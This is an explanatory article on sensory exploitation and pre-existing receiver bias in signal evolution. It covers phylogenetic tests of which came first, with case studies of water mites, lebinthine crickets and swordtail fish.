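# Sensory exploitation and receiver bias in the evolution of signals

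## What sensory exploitation is and how it is tested

Sensory exploitation is an idea from evolutionary biology about how animal signals begin. A new colour, call or scent can spread because it triggers a response that other animals already had for unrelated reasons. Biologists have developed the idea mostly by studying courtship, where the question of why females prefer certain male features goes back to Charles Darwin.

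The fiddler crab *Uca beebei* is a simple example. Males live in burrows, wave a claw at passing females, and sometimes build a mud pillar at the burrow entrance. A female looking for a mate crosses open ground between burrows, where she is easier prey. Crabs in that position tend to head for upright objects, such as mangrove roots that stick up through the mud, and hide behind them. The pillar appears to exploit this habit. A female who takes cover at a pillar ends up next to the male who built it, which makes her more likely to mate with him.

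A *signal* is a trait or act that evolved, or was otherwise selected, because of its effect on those who perceive it. The *sender* produces the signal, and the *receiver* perceives it and responds. The pillar is a signal, the male is its sender, and the female is its receiver. The mangrove root affects her in much the same way, but it is not a signal, because mangroves did not evolve roots to attract crabs.

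*Mate choice* is the process by which animals of one sex accept some partners and reject others. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, define a mating preference as a bias in mate choice that skews matings towards partners with particular features. Darwin used mate choice to explain features like the peacock's tail, which seems to hinder survival. In 1871 he proposed that some features evolve because they help animals win matings, either as weapons against rivals or as ornaments that attract the other sex. Ryan (2023), in *Sexual Selection and the Animal's Mating Mind*, recounts that biologists readily accepted the idea about weapons but resisted the one about ornaments, and mostly neglected the theory of female choice for a century. Interest revived in the 1970s, largely through Robert Trivers, who pointed out that females invest more in each egg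 than males do in each sperm and so have more reason to choose carefully. Some males are choosy and some females are ornamented, but biologists conventionally write of choosing females and ornamented males. The reasoning is the same with the sexes swapped.

### Why females prefer some males to others

The simplest explanation for female choice is *direct benefits*, in which the preferred male supplies food, a safe territory or care for the young. A female who picks such males raises more offspring, and her daughters inherit her preference. Lindsay and colleagues expect this kind of choice to matter most in species that must form pairs quickly, such as migrating songbirds. But direct benefits explain much less in the many species whose males contribute only sperm.

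The *good genes* hypothesis is meant for such species. A male's ornament advertises genes that help him survive, and a female who chooses him passes those genes to her offspring. Theory shows that this can work, and Ryan has no doubt that it happens, but he describes the estimates of its effect in nature as relatively small. The hypothesis also faces the lek paradox, named after the display grounds (leks) where males of some species gather. If every female picks the males with the best genes, those genes should soon spread to all males, leaving females nothing to choose between. In an influential argument based on a good-genes model and rates of evolution in the fossil record, Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton concluded that selection on a preference through the genes of the offspring is weak compared with selection on the female herself. Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments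 that indirect selection on mate preference*, disputes this, arguing that the relative strength of the two has to be measured and cannot be settled by theory alone.

Ronald Fisher described the *runaway process* in 1930. It can exaggerate an ornament that reveals nothing about the male, not even whether he has useful genes. Suppose some females happen to prefer long tails and some males happen to have them. When they mate, their offspring of both sexes tend to inherit both kinds of gene, although only the sons show the tail and only the daughters act on the preference. Geneticists call this non-random association of gene variants *linkage disequilibrium*. The long-tailed sons then win more matings, which also spreads the preference genes they carry. As the preference becomes more common, long-tailed males gain a greater mating advantage. The 2022 review *Darwin Versus Wallace* describes this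 as a positive feedback in which preference and ornament grow more extreme together until the ornament reduces survival enough to stop the process.

Basolo (1996), in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, adds a less familiar possibility, *correlated effects*. Males may prefer some feature in females, and because the sexes share most of their genes, females may inherit the same preference, so long as it does little to reduce their fitness.

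### Hypotheses that start with the receiver

All these explanations concern what happens once a male trait and a preference for it both exist. They are less helpful in explaining why the first females to encounter a long tail would have responded to it. Females also use their eyes, ears and brains to find food, avoid predators and get around their habitat, and these organs respond to some things more strongly than to others. A tendency to respond more to some stimuli than to others is called a *receiver bias* if it did not arise in the context of the signal in question. A bias that existed before the signal it favours is a *pre-existing bias*.

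Several biologists arrived at this idea separately, which is one reason it has so many names. In 1977 George Barlow suggested that signals should evolve towards whatever form receivers perceive best. In 1984 Mary Jane West-Eberhard described sensory traps, in which a sender exploits a response that selection had favoured in another context, and John Christy later developed this idea into a full hypothesis about mimicry in courtship. John Endler and a co-author introduced the term "sensory drive" in 1988, and Michael Ryan introduced "sensory exploitation" in 1990. That same year, Alexandra Basolo proposed a way to test for pre-existing biases and argued that they could lie in higher brain processing as well as in the senses.

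Pre-existing bias is the broadest hypothesis about receivers and includes both sensory exploitation and the sensory trap. The bias can occur anywhere between the sense organ and the final decision, and it can favour a trait that no male has yet evolved. Biologists call such a preference a *latent preference* or hidden preference, and a species may carry one for a very long time before a mutation supplies the trait.

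*The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, a modelling paper from 2012, describes two sources of receiver bias. Natural selection may have tuned females to respond to food or danger, and males then evolve a trait that triggers the same response. Or the bias may be a side effect of how the animal's body works, one that selection never favoured. Other biases may be left over from a function the species has since lost, or may have begun as a harmless mutation. Some may already be useful in courtship but be so basic to the senses that they also favour quite different signals.

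*Sensory exploitation* originally had a narrower meaning. Ryan emphasized males modifying a trait they already had, such as a call, until it suited the female's senses. For example, if females' ears were most sensitive at one pitch, male calls would drift towards that pitch over many generations because those calls would reach females best. The term has since widened, and its useful modern sense is the evolution of a signal that gains its effect from a pre-existing bias of any kind, anywhere in the animal.

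A *sensory trap* is a signal that imitates a stimulus, such as food or eggs, to which the receiver has a useful response in another context. The crab's pillar is one because it imitates a root. The imitation only has to be close enough to trigger the response, which the receiver cannot easily lose because she needs it elsewhere. A female water mite that ignored vibrations in the water to avoid being fooled by courting males would also miss prey. Traps can work through fear as well as appetite. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment*, a 2016 study of another fiddler crab, gives orange colouring in guppies that eat orange food as a disputed example of attraction, and describes other male signals that work by triggering a female's defences against predators.

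*Sensory drive* covers much more ground. It is a theory of how habitat, senses and signals shape one another's evolution, and it is easiest to follow by imagining a fish population that moves from clear water into murky water:

1. The light is different, so selection changes the fishes' eyes, first of all for finding food and spotting predators.
2. With different eyes, females find different male colours conspicuous, and their preferences shift.
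3. Males with the newly conspicuous colours win more matings, and those colours spread.
4. Males do better if they display in places and at times of day where their colours show up well to females and badly to predators.
5. Displaying in those places exposes the fish to new light, new prey and new predators, and selection on the eyes begins again.

A pre-existing bias corresponds to steps 2 and 3 of this loop. Sensory drive also explains why receivers have the biases they do and why those biases keep changing. Another approach, *receiver psychology*, is the study of how receivers' perception, learning and memory shape the form of signals.

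Writers do not always distinguish these terms. Taylor and Hunter, in an encyclopedia entry on sensory exploitation, list sensory bias, sensory drive and sensory trap as synonyms. This matters little as long as one asks, in each case, what the pre-existing response was for and how the male trait relates to it.

Receiver-first hypotheses do not exclude the older explanations. A receiver bias can favor a new trait at first, after which Fisher's process exaggerates it, or the trait comes to reflect the male's health and good-genes selection takes over. Lindsay and colleagues go further, arguing that a receiver bias is enough both to start an ornament and to drive it to extremes, with no genetic link between ornament and preference. They suggest that receiver bias may be the appropriate null model of sexual selection, the explanation to rule out before considering others. Other biologists have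 instead used the later mathematical form of Fisher's runaway as the null model.

### The test: which came first?

These hypotheses make many of the same predictions about living animals, including that females prefer the trait and that males who have it get more matings. They differ on the order in which the trait and the preference evolved. If the trait began to evolve because of a pre-existing bias, the preference is older. Good genes and many forms of direct benefit suggest that the trait came first, since females gain nothing by preferring an indicator that does not yet exist. In Fisher's process the two evolve together. Basolo therefore treats an older preference as the unique prediction of the pre-existing bias model, though she grants that any of the other processes might accidentally produce a preference for a trait that males do not yet have.

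She sets three criteria for showing that a pre-existing bias played a role:

1. Females prefer the trait in males of their own species.
2. Lack of the trait is the ancestral state in the group.
3. In a species that still has the ancestral state, females prefer the trait even though their own males never generally had it.

To test the third criterion, which is the most important, researchers give males a feature that their species lacks, using an artificial attachment or a synthetic call, and see whether females like it. If they do, their preference cannot be a response to anything that males of their species normally display. The second criterion is also needed because, if the males' ancestors had the trait and lost it, the females' preference may be left over from that time.

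Basolo adds a fourth criterion for calling the bias *sensory*, a measurable bias in a particular sense that predicts the direction of the preference. An ear most sensitive at a certain pitch would qualify if females also preferred calls near that pitch. In 1996 she knew of only one case that met all four criteria, the túngara frog and a close relative. She hesitated to include males that exploit how females detect prey, because recognising prey may involve a good deal of processing in the brain. Many cases called sensory exploitation have met at most the first three criteria, so "pre-existing bias" is the safer label for them.

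### How to infer what ancestors preferred

Two of these criteria concern animals that died long ago. Fossils may show whether a male had a long tail fin, but choice experiments require living animals. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, a multi-species experiment from 2023, starts from this limitation. The researchers test living species with and without the ornament to infer what their common ancestor was like.

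The inference uses a *phylogeny*, a tree of descent showing which species share more recent ancestors. Biologists usually build it from evidence such as DNA or anatomy, then place traits and preferences on it. In an invented example with four bird species, A and B are each other's closest relatives, C's line split off before A and B parted, and D's line split off earlier still. Researchers note which species have males with a red crest, then offer females a choice between crested and crestless males of their own species, using false crests where necessary.

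| Species | Do males have a crest? | Do females prefer a crest? |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | no |

D is the *outgroup*, a related species outside the group under study, which biologists use to infer the ancestral state. Since D has neither the crest nor the preference, the simplest assumption is that the common ancestor of all four species had neither. Biologists then apply *parsimony*, choosing the history that needs the fewest evolutionary changes.

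Under the "preference first" hypothesis, a crest can evolve only in a lineage whose females already like crests. The preference evolves once, in the common ancestor of A, B and C, and the crest evolves once, in the later ancestor shared only by A and B, for a total of two changes. C inherits the preference but never evolves the crest.

Under the trait-first hypothesis, the preference can evolve only in a lineage whose males already have crests. C's females have the preference, so C's ancestors must have had the crest. The crest therefore appears in the common ancestor of A, B and C, the preference follows in that same ancestor, and C's males later lose the crest. This history takes three changes, so parsimony favours preference first, which requires fewer.

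Then someone tests a fifth species, E, whose line split off after D's and before C's. Its males have crests, but its females have no preference for them. The trait-first history can accommodate E and still needs three changes. The crest appears a little earlier, in the ancestor that E shares with A, B and C, the preference appears after E's line splits off, and C loses its crest as before.

The preference-first history now needs four changes. E's crest requires an earlier preference, so the preference must appear in the ancestor of A, B, C and E. The crest then appears in the ancestor of A and B, and separately in E, whose females later lose the preference. Adding a single species has reversed the answer. If we relax the rule and let E's crest evolve for some unrelated purpose, such as fights between males, the preference-first history needs three changes and the two histories tie.

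The example shows how small a difference can change the conclusion, and why the choice of species matters so much. A good choice can also avoid a problem. When biologists could not agree on the family tree of the swordtail fishes, Basolo got around the dispute by testing females from a genus outside the group.

Parsimony treats every change as equally likely, although losing an ornament may be much easier than evolving one. It also cannot put two changes in order if no surviving line branched off between them. If C were missing from the original four species, the tree would show that the crest and the preference both evolved between the split from D and the split between A and B, but not which came first. A trait that quickly follows a preference can therefore leave the same pattern as a trait and preference that evolve together, as one expects from Fisher's process. A preference that quickly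 follows a trait, as good genes might produce, can also leave this pattern. So a study that finds the preference and the trait in exactly the same species has not refuted sensory exploitation. A preference in species whose ancestors never had the trait is much better evidence for sensory exploitation, because the other hypotheses have trouble explaining it.

### What "exploitation" does and does not imply

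Sensory exploitation means that a signal originated by triggering a response receivers already had. Unlike "exploitation" in everyday use, the term does not imply that the receiver is harmed, and a phylogeny cannot show whether harm occurs.

A female may well be harmed by responding to a signal that exploits her senses. If the signal mimics food, she loses time and may mate with a male she would otherwise have passed over. But she may also benefit, as when a female fiddler crab next to a pillar can be less watchful and so has more time to look over the male who built it. More generally, a signal that suits her senses is easier to find, so she is exposed to predators for less time and has more time to feed. The response may also make no difference to her. The effect on males is more predictable because, as Basolo points out, a trait that spreads because of a pre-existing bias is by definition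 adaptive for males in winning mates, whatever the bias was originally for.

A signal that begins by exploiting a sensory bias can later become informative. Suppose males evolve a red patch because females are drawn to red fruit. If only well-fed males can grow a bright patch, females who follow their existing taste for red will tend to choose well-fed mates, and the patch will become informative without any change in female preference. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a sensory trap led to reliable communication while receivers kept their response to the original stimulus outside mating.

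The preference can also change after the trait appears. Basolo suggests comparing how strongly females prefer a trait in species whose males have it and in related species whose males never had it. The preference should be stronger where males have the trait if Fisher's process or selection for good genes began to act on the preference after the trait appeared, and weaker there if responding to the trait has reduced females' fitness.

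## Water mites and crickets: courtship that imitates prey or predators

Females of the water mite *Neumania papillator* cannot ignore vibrations without missing prey. The species is a soft-bodied relative of spiders, about half a millimetre long as an adult, that lives on water plants in North America. Heather Proctor, then at the University of Toronto, described its courtship in 1991 and argued that males get a female's attention by imitating her prey. She tested the idea first by comparing hungry and well-fed females, and a year later by building an evolutionary tree. The hunger test supported her idea, but the tree did not settle the question. The mite has still become a standard example of sensory exploitation.

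### How the mite hunts and courts

Both sexes hunt by ambush. The mite stands on a plant with its four hind legs and holds its four front legs out into the water, a posture called the *net stance*. It preys on copepods, small crustaceans that make the water vibrate as they swim. The mite turns towards the vibrations and clutches at their source. Its eyes cannot form images, so it cannot identify the source by sight before it grabs.

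A male in search of a mate leaves his perch and goes looking, on foot or by swimming. Courtship then runs as follows:

1. He circles slowly around a female, trembling his first and second legs close to her.
2. The female, still in the net stance, turns towards him and often clutches him. She does not injure him, and he carries on.
3. He deposits between six and eighteen *spermatophores*, or packets of sperm, on the surface in front of her.
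4. For about a minute he fans and jerks his hindmost legs over the packets, which sends a current of water across them and towards her.
5. If she is receptive, she rubs the underside of her body over the packets and later moves them to her genital opening.

Proctor saw females stop hunting and begin courting only after chemical signals had reached them, and the male's fanning probably carries those signals. Rival males also seem to treat the fanning as important. Several may tremble around one female without hostility, but once one has deposited his sperm packets, another will often trample them and then try to disrupt the fanning. Any imitation of prey is therefore confined to steps 1 and 2, where it turns the female towards the male. She later accepts or ignores his sperm for other reasons.

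### The hunger experiment

Proctor hypothesized that a male's trembling legs produce vibrations like those of a swimming copepod and so trigger the female's response to prey. Hungry predators should respond more readily to prey than full ones, so if females take a trembling male for prey, hungry females should turn and clutch more often. Proctor fed some captive females and not others, and watched how they responded to courting males. The unfed females turned towards males and clutched them significantly more than the fed females did.

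The test is a good one because hunger should affect hunting, but there is no obvious reason for it to increase interest in mating. If trembling were an ordinary courtship signal, hunger should make no difference, or perhaps make females less responsive, since a starving female has less to put into eggs. Proctor also observed that virgin females stayed with courting males longer than females who had already mated. This suggests that the system controlling whether a female stays is separate from the one that makes a hungry female grab the male.

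The result could also arise if hungry animals are more alert to everything. To rule that out, an experimenter would also need to present a vibration unlike a copepod's and show that hunger has less effect on the mites' response to it. Still, imitation of prey is the simplest explanation, because a mite in the net stance is waiting for the vibrations of prey, and hunger strengthened the same turning and clutching that she uses on copepods.

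The male mostly gains information about where the female is. He cannot see her, and he needs to put his sperm packets directly in front of her. When she turns and clutches him, he learns that she is there and which way she is facing. Proctor suggested that her clutch also keeps him from depositing sperm on an empty leaf, which he might do if he relied only on the chemical traces females leave on their perches. Proctor saw males tremble at perches that females had recently left, but never saw one deposit packets there.

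This gives the male little power over the female. As far as Proctor could tell, he did not favour hungry females when depositing his sperm packets, and a female who clutches him out of hunger still has to take up the sperm herself. The mistake probably does her little harm, perhaps no more than a wasted grab for a copepod.

### Which came first, the stance or the trembling?

The hunger experiment tested living mites, so it could not show whether females hunted in the net stance before males began to tremble. Trembling is sensory exploitation in the full sense only if they did. To test this, Proctor (1992) used 28 characters of anatomy and behaviour to build an evolutionary tree of *N. papillator*, nine other species from its family (the Unionicolidae) and three outgroup species, then mapped hunting and courtship behaviour onto the tree. If males exploited an existing way of hunting, trembling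 should have evolved only in lineages that already used the net stance.

Two histories fit the data equally well. In the first, the net stance evolved once, and trembling later evolved twice, in separate lineages that already had the stance, as sensory exploitation predicts. In the second, the stance and trembling both appeared in the common ancestor of *Neumania* and a related genus, *Unionicola*. Because the two histories fit equally well, the second must include an extra change, presumably the later loss of trembling in one lineage.

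The joint-origin history is not evidence against exploitation, because it puts both changes on the same branch, where parsimony cannot determine their order. Trembling does not come before the stance in either history, so Proctor's hypothesis passed a test it could have failed. However, it did not gain the positive support that only the stance-first history would have given.

Short accounts of the mite usually say that males hijack an ability that females already had. The hunger experiment supports the hijacking, but the data don't favor the ability evolving before the males' courtship over the two evolving together.

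If trembling is easier to lose than to evolve, the joint-origin history, in which trembling evolved once and was lost once, is more likely. But the mites' ancestors may have sensed the vibrations of prey before they began holding four legs out to do it, so the sensory ability could be older than trembling even if the net stance is not. Neither argument does much to break the tie. Better evidence would come from a species that hunts in the net stance, does not tremble, and belongs to a line that split off before the trembling species diverged from one another.

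Since 1992 biologists have learned to build trees from DNA, which avoids relying on 28 characters that someone had to pick and score by eye. The obvious candidate for rechecking the 1992 tree is *Higher-level molecular phylogeny of the water mites* (Dabert, Proctor and Dabert 2016), which used several molecular markers and sampled every superfamily of water mites. It covers both of the important genera, with three species of *Unionicola* and two of *Neumania*, one of them identified as *N. distincta*. But *N. papillator* is not named among them, and five species are too few to redo a comparison that depended on the behaviour of ten members of the family. The study focused on much older events, such as the origin of water mites about 235 million years ago. Its molecular tree closely matched the leg structure and movement of larvae but matched other features of anatomy and behaviour less well,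 which is a mild warning about the 1992 tree.

A newer tree does not resolve the 1992 tie either. In *From genomic conflict to ecological adaptation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the mitochondrial genomes of 68 water mites, the largest such sample so far. They ran nine analyses, combining three versions of the data with three statistical models. Some of the deeper relationships changed between analyses, including those of the Hygrobatoidea, the superfamily to which *Neumania* belongs. This leaves some doubt about which mites are the nearest relatives of *Neumania*'s family, which could affect the choice of outgroups. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the history of five anatomical features, but not of hunting or courtship. Resolving the tie would require sequencing the species whose behaviour Proctor recorded, and preferably observing more species.

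### Crickets that call like bats

The male mite seems to imitate the female's prey. In one group of crickets, males seem to have exploited a sound that females wanted to escape.

In most cricket species, the male sings from a fixed spot, usually at 2 to 8 kilohertz, and the female walks to him. By contrast, Gaiddon, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *The harmonic-dominant signals in animal communication*, give a range of 10 to 28 kilohertz for the songs of the lebinthines, a tropical tribe of about 180 species. This range overlaps with the calls bats use to find insects, and other crickets avoid such sounds.

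Hannah ter Hofstede of Dartmouth College noticed that lebinthine females in her laboratory never went to a singing male. Kingwell's *Cricket males’ aggressive take on ‘Marco Polo’ sets the stage* describes the experiments that followed. Ter Hofstede and her colleagues tested three lebinthine species and two related species with ordinary low-pitched songs. They played each female recordings of her own species' males under red light, which crickets cannot see. Females of the two species with low-pitched songs walked towards the sound. Lebinthine females stayed where they were and answered each call with a quick movement like a small push-up, which shook the surface beneath them. They did this only for high-pitched calls.

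The researchers then put live males in with the females. A male called, the female replied with a push-up, and he moved a few centimetres towards the vibrations, stopped and called again. The pair repeated this until they met. The male cricket uses the female's vibrations to locate her, as the male mite uses the female's clutch.

The push-up reminded ter Hofstede of the *acoustic startle response*, a fast twitch that crickets make at high-pitched sounds and that may give them a few milliseconds' head start in escaping a bat. She therefore played high and low sounds to two lebinthine species and four related field crickets. No species startled at low sounds. High sounds made all four field crickets twitch hard enough to send vibrations through the surface they stood on, and the songs of male lebinthines were high enough to trigger this twitch. The lebinthines did not startle at any pitch,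 and did push-ups only in response to the calls of their own species' males.

Ter Hofstede, Schöneich and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of a Communication System by Sensory Exploitation of Startle Behavior*, conclude that the female's reply most likely evolved from a startle response. The comparison with field crickets is the one Basolo's third criterion requires, except that field crickets do not prefer the sound their own males lack. On this account, they share with the lebinthines' ancestors a startle reaction that happens to be useful to males.

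### Evidence from nerves, ears and wings

A field cricket's ears are in its front legs, and two nerve cells carry most of what it hears to its brain. AN1 responds best to the low pitch of the male's song, and its activity leads the female to approach. AN2 responds to high pitches and triggers escape. According to the review *Neurophysiology goes wild*, activity in one auditory nerve cell is both necessary and sufficient to make a flying cricket steer away from pulses of ultrasound.

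When ter Hofstede and colleagues recorded from the corresponding cells in lebinthines, they found only cells tuned to high pitches. The cells' sensitivity at each pitch matched how loud a call had to be at that pitch for the female to reply. So a lebinthine female appears to hear her mate through the kind of channel that other crickets use to hear bats, and she may be deaf to ordinary cricket song. Kingwell reports that the recordings fit two explanations. Lebinthines may have lost AN1 and come to use AN2 in courtship, or AN1 may have become tuned to higher pitches. The first would be a clearer case of males exploiting an escape circuit, though ter Hofstede regards both as compatible with sensory exploitation.

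The ear itself also differs. A cricket's ear has a front and a back eardrum, and field crickets hear mostly through the back one. Schneider, Römer and colleagues (2017), in *Hearing with exceptionally thin tympana*, measured the front eardrum in seven species of Eneopterinae, the subfamily that includes the lebinthines. It was typically about 1 micrometre thick or less, compared with about 20 micrometres in the field cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus*. At its thinnest point in the lebinthine *Lebinthus bitaeniatus* it was 0.35 micrometres, the thinnest known in any cricket.

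They then measured how fast the eardrums moved in response to sound by bouncing a laser off them. The front eardrum of *L. bitaeniatus* moved about five times as fast at 22 kilohertz as at 5, which suits a species that sings at around 20. The field cricket's back eardrum moved about equally fast at both frequencies.

Three tribes related to the lebinthines also have the thin front eardrum, and their males sing low songs. Schneider and colleagues infer that the thin eardrum evolved in the common ancestor of all four tribes, before the lebinthines' high song, and that the song later exploited it. That order fits a pre-existing bias. But the relatives' low songs contain strong *harmonics*, fainter tones at whole-number multiples of the main pitch, and Schneider and colleagues allow that these may make a male more attractive or easier to locate. If the eardrum became thin because it helped females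 hear harmonics in courtship songs, then it did not evolve outside courtship, and only the startle and the nerve cells support a bias in the strict sense.

Harmonics may also explain how males got from a low song to a high one. A gradual rise in pitch would have had to pass through pitches too high for females to approach and too low to startle them. Gaiddon and colleagues describe how the song could skip these pitches, through what biologists call harmonic-hopping. A cricket sings by scraping one forewing against the other, and the wing membranes amplify some of the resulting tones more than others. In *Nisitrus malaya*, a low-singing relative, the main tone is at about 7 kilohertz, with clear harmonics near 13 and 19. The lebinthine *Ponca hebardi* still scrapes at a low rate, but its wings amplify the third harmonic, at about 18 kilohertz, so that it is the loudest. The main pitch apparently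 jumped without passing through the range in between, and phylogenetic studies place a jump of this kind at the base of the lebinthine tribe.

In *The Startling Evolution of a Love Song*, the science journalist Ed Yong (2016) describes how the rest may have followed. Females startled at high-pitched sounds, producing vibrations that revealed their location. Males who followed these vibrations reached females before their competitors did. Males whose songs contained more high-pitched sound could then trigger the vibrations themselves, so selection favoured them. Eventually females replaced the involuntary startle with a milder movement that served as a reply.

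### A relative that does not startle

*Nisitrus vittatus* does not fit this story easily. It belongs to one of the low-singing tribes with the thin front eardrum, so it is more closely related to the lebinthines than field crickets are. Schneider and colleagues point out that its females approach only the 6-kilohertz part of the male's song. They do not show the typical startle at 14 kilohertz or give a vibrational reply.

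| Crickets | Main pitch of male song | What the female does at low-pitched song | What she does at high-pitched sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field crickets | low | walks towards it | startles |
| *Nisitrus vittatus* | low, with strong harmonics | walks towards it | no typical startle, no reply |
| Lebinthines | high | does not respond | replies to her own species' males with vibrations |

The hypothesis requires that the lebinthines' ancestors startled when males first sang at high frequencies. They may have done so, with lebinthines later turning the startle into a reply and *N. vittatus* independently losing it. Alternatively, the common ancestor of *N. vittatus* and the lebinthines may have already lost the startle, and lebinthines may have evolved their reply from something else. Each history requires two changes, so parsimony favors neither, as was the case for the mites.

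However, there is more evidence for the crickets than for the mites. The female's push-up produces vibrations much like those of a startle, and lebinthine nerve cells are tuned like the bat-detecting cell, as expected if the reply evolved from the startle. *N. vittatus* may also keep an altered remnant of the startle response. The most useful next step would be to test for the startle in the other two low-singing tribes, the Xenogryllini and the Eneopterini.

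*Ponca hebardi* lives in Panama, far from the Asian lebinthines in which researchers first described the exchange of calls and vibrations, but its females also answer male calls with vibrations. This suggests that the whole tribe inherited the system from a common ancestor that lived at about the time bats evolved echolocation. If the dates are right, crickets had little time to evolve a startle response to bats before lebinthine males exploited it, unless the response first served as a defence against some other danger.

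### When the trap becomes a conversation

*Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* classes the lebinthine call as a sensory trap. This seems right as an account of the call's origin, but it fits living lebinthines less well, because females no longer startle and they answer the calls of their own males. Female water mites still hunt with the response that males trigger, so if the male's signal is a sensory trap, it still works as one.

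Ter Hofstede considers "exploitation" a slightly misleading word for the crickets, because a female who stays put and lets the male come to her avoids a walk that might expose her to predators. According to Kingwell, ter Hofstede also argues that such a specialised exchange would not have evolved if it harmed females much. This inference is reasonable but indirect, and it concerns the system as it is now. The first females that males found through their startle response may have been worse off for it. It is also unclear how much lebinthines lose by no longer startling at bats.

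The male's call may now also carry information about him. In *L. bitaeniatus* it consists of a variable number of separate ticks followed by a fast trill. *Efficacy constraints on female directional preference stabilize a male call component* reports that larger males put more pulses into the trill, while the number of ticks has no such relation to size. A female could in principle use the trill to judge a male's size, which she could not do through a startle reflex alone.

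### What a hunger test can show, and what a tree can

Proctor's hunger test shows how the male's signal works on living females. She varied their hunger and found that their response to courtship changed with it, which linked the response directly to hunting. A phylogenetic tree cannot establish this link. Even proof that the net stance is millions of years older than the trembling would not tell us whether females respond to trembling because it feels like a copepod or for some reason unrelated to food.

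But the hunger test, though a good experiment, would have given the same result if the stance and the trembling had evolved together, or if males had trembled first and females had later begun to hunt by the same vibrations. Only a comparison across species can establish which came first, and the mites' phylogenetic tree leaves the order unresolved.

Proctor could use hunger in her experiment because female mites still hunt. Lebinthine females no longer startle, so a similar experiment that made them more or less afraid of bats would reveal little about how their reply began. The evidence has to come from relatives that kept the startle response, which is why it matters so much that one of them, *N. vittatus*, seems to have lost it.

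## Swordtail fish: did the preference come before the sword?

The evolutionary trees of the water mites and the crickets did not settle whether the female's response was older than the male's signal. Swordtail fish offer a better chance of an answer because Alexandra Basolo tested this question in them. In 1990 she reported that females of a swordless species prefer males with artificial swords, and textbooks soon adopted the fish as a standard example of a pre-existing bias. Four years later a new evolutionary tree seemed to weaken her claim, and biologists still disagree about whether it did.

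### The fish and the sword

*Xiphophorus* is a genus of small freshwater fish that live between northern Mexico and Guatemala. It belongs to the Poeciliidae, a family of mostly live-bearing fish that includes guppies and mollies. Biologists have described 26 species and divide them into southern swordtails, northern swordtails and platyfish. When a male swordtail matures, the lowest rays of his tail fin grow backwards into a coloured sword, which in some species is as long as his body. He displays it in courtship, but it probably also slows his swimming and makes him easier for predators to see.

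According to Basolo, a complete sword has elongated rays, a black stripe along the lower edge, another along the upper edge, and a band of yellow, orange or green between the stripes. All southern swordtails and most northern ones have swords, while platyfish do not. But in two species usually grouped with the platyfish, *X. xiphidium* and *X. andersi*, males grow a short, uncoloured point at the bottom of the tail fin, which Basolo calls a *protrusion*. Much of the later argument depends on whether a protrusion counts as a sword.

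### Plastic swords on swordless males

Basolo first showed that female green swordtails, *X. helleri*, prefer males of their own species with longer swords. This met the first of her three criteria for a pre-existing bias, but it could not show whether the preference or the sword evolved first.

Basolo attached plastic swords to male platyfish and let females choose between pairs of males. One male in each pair wore a coloured sword with black stripes and a yellow centre, like that of a green swordtail, and the other wore a clear piece of the same length. Both males had gone through the same surgery and carried a similar attachment, so any difference in the females' response had to come from what they saw. She ran this test on two platyfish species, *X. maculatus* and *X. variatus*, and later on *Priapella olmecae*, which belongs to a separate genus whose five described species all lack swords.

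| Species | Females that preferred the coloured sword | Probability of so lopsided a result if females were indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| *X. maculatus* | 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| *X. variatus* | 6 of 6 | 0.03 |
| *Priapella olmecae* | 13 of 14 | 0.002 |

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution. An indifferent female is equally likely to favour either male, so the chance that six such females all favour the sword is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Basolo used a two-tailed test, which adds the equally extreme outcome of all six favouring the swordless male. The total is 2 in 64, or about 0.03, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. For *Priapella*, there are 14 ways for exactly one female to favour the swordless male and one way for none to do so. That gives 15 outcomes out of 16,384, and doubling it gives about 0.002.

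With only six females, the test could give a significant result only if all of them made the same choice. If one platyfish had chosen differently, the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance would have been 14 in 64, or 0.22. Six out of six is also compatible with a weak preference across the species. If only 54% of females favoured swords, all six in a sample would still favour them about one time in forty. But two unanimous samples are unlikely unless the preference is common. If 80% of females in both platyfish species favoured swords, both samples would be unanimous only about 7% of the time. Haines and Gould confirmed the result for *X. variatus* in 1994.

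I would therefore

 trust these tests on the direction of the preference more than on its strength. Their other limit has nothing to do with the number of fish. An argument about ancestors counts species, and 13 females out of 14 still make up only one species of *Priapella*.

### What the females respond to

The plastic swords differed from the clear pieces in colour, contrast and how long they made the male look, and they were new to every female in the test. Any of these could have produced the preference, and Basolo left open whether the bias was for swords or for something more general.

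Basolo then measured the *preference function* of *P. olmecae* females, which is how their response changed with sword length. She gave each of 12 females a different male, with a companion female present, and assigned his sword length at random. Females spent more time in courtship with longer-sworded males, and the correlation was very strong (r = 0.9). With 12 females, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.97, but even 0.7 would be a clear trend. However, all the swords were long, roughly 24 to 38 millimetres. The first swords were presumably much shorter and perhaps colourless, and Basolo acknowledged that nobody knew whether females would like them.

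Basolo (1998), in *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, compared *Priapella olmecae* with the green swordtail. The swordless *P. olmecae* had the stronger preference for sword length, whereas Fisher's process or good genes would predict the reverse. So the bias has changed since the two lineages split. Perhaps females in sworded species lost time or were more exposed to predators when they chose males with long swords, and selection weakened their preference. Or the preference may have grown stronger in *Priapella*. A comparison of two species cannot distinguish these possibilities.

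In the same year, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans proposed that the bias is a preference for large males, and that a sword makes a male look larger. They showed female green swordtails edited video of a courting male, and the females preferred him with his sword. The preference disappeared when Rosenthal and Evans enlarged the swordless male until he was as long overall as the sworded one. The sword's black margin may also contribute, since Caves and Kelley (2025), in *The perceptual effects of signal components*, link it to how well females tell males of different sizes apart.

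In *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, Ord (2026) treats it as settled that the preference is for size. He argues that growing a bigger body is physiologically difficult and that the sword makes a male look bigger. He suggests that male sailfin mollies achieve the same effect with an enlarged dorsal fin, and male mosquitofish with a large gonopodium, the modified anal fin that transfers sperm.

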